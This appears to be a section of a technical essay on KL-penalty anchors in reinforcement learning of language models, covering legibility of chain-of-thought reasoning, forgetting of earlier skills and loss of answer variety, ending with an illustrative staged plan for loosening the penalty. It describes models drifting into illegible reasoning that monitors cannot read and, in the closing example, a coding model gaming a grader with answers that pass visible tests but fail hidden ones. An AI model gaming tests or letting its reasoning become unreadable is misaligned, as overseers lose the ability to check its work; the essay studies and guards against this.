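People and monitoring systems read a model's written reasoning to look for mistakes and bad intentions. A reward that depends only on the final answer gives the model no incentive to keep that reasoning readable.

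*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* describes how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, R1's predecessor, by reinforcement learning directly from the pretrained model. R1-Zero earned rewards only for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the right places. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, but its reasoning became hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single response. Training included a KL penalty (β = 0.001), but the developers reset the reference to the current model every 400 steps of the 10,400-step run, so the penalty never kept the model's writing close to the pretrained model's for long.

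For R1, the developers added a reward for consistent language:

words in the target language / all words in the reasoning.

In a test on a model with 7 billion parameters, consistency gradually got worse without the reward. With it, consistency stayed stable, math scores were about the same and coding scores were slightly lower.

R1's training also began with thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. At that stage the model scored 59.0% on AIME 2024, but the finished R1 reached 79.8%, slightly above R1-Zero. R1-Zero still did better on a Chinese math olympiad, scoring 88.1% to R1's 78.8%. R1 also trained on many general tasks, so readability may account for little of that difference.

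Mixing languages may help a model reason. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) traced the mixing to reinforcement learning on checkable answers, and found that forcing a model to use one language significantly lowered its accuracy on a set of math problems. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found more mixing on harder tasks and in science and math. Both results are consistent with the small loss DeepSeek saw.

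Some reasoning is unreadable in any language. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* evaluated 14 models. R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often wrote nonsensical phrases and random words before giving a coherent final answer. Claude models were notably more legible, so illegible reasoning isn't inevitable. Newer models also show signs of drift. Belshaw (2026) reports secondhand that Anthropic saw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 sometimes use invented jargon and odd punctuation during long reinforcement-learning runs. These models differ in many ways besides their anchors, so the comparison can't show how much a stronger penalty would have helped.

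In a forum discussion, *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought*, one participant quotes OpenAI's o3 writing "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions." Repeating a word is hardly an efficient code, so the participant thinks o3's style simply drifted because nothing in training discouraged it. R1's language reward would give the phrase the maximum score because every word in it is English.

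*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points to the more demanding standard of whether a weaker model can follow the reasoning. It notes that reasoning can look coherent at each point and still skip steps that only a strong model could fill in. A developer could test for this by removing the final answer from the reasoning and checking whether a weaker model can work out the answer from the rest.

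### Earlier skills and variety

A model can also forget skills that the new task doesn't use. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared fine-tuning on examples to reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. They trained a language model on math, chemistry questions or using software tools, and a robot model on picking up a can. When both methods reached the same level of skill on the new task, reinforcement learning left earlier skills almost unchanged, while fine-tuning often damaged them.

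The best predictor of forgetting was KL(original‖trained), measured on the new task. A curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models. Shenfeld and colleagues think models trained with reinforcement learning forget less because they learn from their own answers, and so tend to stay close to the original model.

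To check that forgetting depended on the distance and not the algorithm, they worked out which labels for the image task would allow perfect accuracy with the least divergence. Fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), a larger divergence didn't always mean more forgetting. The correlation between the two was only 0.52 across the paper's models, methods and datasets, which corresponds to about 27% of the variation. A developer who drops the penalty can therefore use the divergence as an easily measured warning sign, but still has to retest the agent's skills.

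A model's first answers can also improve while it loses other ways of solving problems. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured this in *The Choice of Divergence* by giving models several attempts at each problem. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to write database queries and also tested it on math, which wasn't part of the training.

| Penalty | Queries, first answer | Queries, 16 attempts | Math, 8 to 64 attempts |
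|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 42.4% | 75.0% | 60.4% |
| None | 58.5% | 67.7% | 52.4% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 48.5% |
| Forward KL, mastered questions only | 60.4% | 71.6% | 61.0% |
| Jensen–Shannon, mastered questions only | 62.8% | 72.4% | 60.2% |

The usual reverse penalty preserved some variety in the queries, but the model lost more of its math ability than it did with no penalty.

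The forward penalty works like rehearsal. Before training, Li and colleagues had the original model answer each question eight times. If it was right at least six times, they saved one of its correct answers, and the penalty kept that answer likely during training. They used no penalty on harder questions. The developer has to generate extra answers before training but doesn't have to run a reference model during it.

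The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the divergence's direction, because the researchers applied the reverse penalty to every question. A reverse penalty on mastered questions alone might also have done better. When they applied the Jensen–Shannon penalty to the whole dataset, the model solved 76.6% of the questions within 16 attempts, more than before training, but accuracy on the first answer fell from 62.8% to 57.4%.

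Training without a penalty also did more harm here than in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments. The tests may partly explain the difference, since a model can lose rare solutions without doing worse on its first answer. But when Li and colleagues trained a stronger math model on math, it solved more problems over many attempts than before, even without a penalty.

### What the substitutes leave out

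Each of these substitutes needs someone, or another model, to say what it should protect, such as a language or a set of questions the model has mastered. An anchor also covers traits that nobody would think to list or test for in advance, such as how often a chatbot mentions goblins. Zhao and colleagues recount how OpenAI rewarded metaphors about creatures when its chatbot was using a "nerdy" persona. The habit spread to other personas, and the chatbot began to mention goblins in conversations where they didn't belong.

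However, an anchor gives such traits little protection unless the penalty is strong. Suppose the original model mentions goblins in 0.1% of its answers and the trained model does so in 5%. That adds about 0.15 nats of divergence, which at β = 0.001 is a penalty of 0.00015. If mentioning goblins raised the average reward by more than that, the reward would outweigh the penalty. At β = 0.05 the penalty is 0.0074, but in the programming experiment a penalty that strong also blocked most of the useful learning. A developer with a very small β may therefore lose little protection against unnamed traits by dropping the anchor.

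Applying the penalty only outside the training task looks like the most promising compromise. It protects the model's default behavior as a whole, including traits that nobody has listed, while letting the model change freely on the task. But it doesn't protect unlisted traits within the task. For example, a penalty applied only outside coding may not stop a coding model from starting to write programs that pass every test but that no person can maintain.

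### Loosening an anchor in stages

The following example shows how a developer could combine these measures. All its thresholds and results are illustrative.

A developer is training a coding model at β = 0.05 and suspects it has passed crossover. The developer plans to lower β to 0.02, then 0.005, then zero, with 200 training steps at each value, but first freezes a copy of the model, measures five properties and sets a threshold for each. The table shows the results after the first two stages.

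| Property and measure | Threshold | Start | After β = 0.02 (step 200) | After β = 0.005 (step 400) | Last checkpoint that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty: answers that pass the visible tests but fail hidden ones | At most 1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 3.5% | Step 200 |
| General conduct: harmful answers to everyday questions | At most 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | Step 400 |
| Readability: reasoning that a weaker model can follow to the answer | Drop of at most 3 points | 91% | 90% | 89% | Step 400 |
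| Earlier skills: average score on tests outside coding | Drop of at most 1 point | 68.0 | 67.8 | 67.5 | Step 400 |
| Variety: problems solved within 16 attempts | Drop of at most 2 points | 74% | 73% | 71% | Step 200 |

The honesty and variety checks failed at step 400, so the developer goes back to step 200, the last checkpoint at which every check passed. The developer uses the cheating answers to find and fix the flaw in the grader. To restore variety, the developer has the step-200 model answer the problems it has mastered and adds those answers to training as rehearsal. The developer then repeats the stage at β = 0.005. If all five properties pass, the developer tries β = 0. If one fails again, β stays at 0.02.

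At each stage, the developer also runs a fork test against a copy that stays at the old β. If the lower β doesn't improve results on the hidden tests, there is no reason to accept even a small loss elsewhere.

The developer compares every result with the original model, not with the previous stage. Otherwise, a permitted drop of 2 points per stage could add up to 6 over three stages. The developer also needs large samples to measure rare failures. Even if none of the answers show cheating, the developer has to check about 300 of them to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%.

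At each stage, a person also reads 50 pairs of answers without a checklist to catch changes that no test covers. Each pair has one answer from the original model and one from the current model. If the new answers keep mentioning goblins, for example, that change becomes the table's sixth row.
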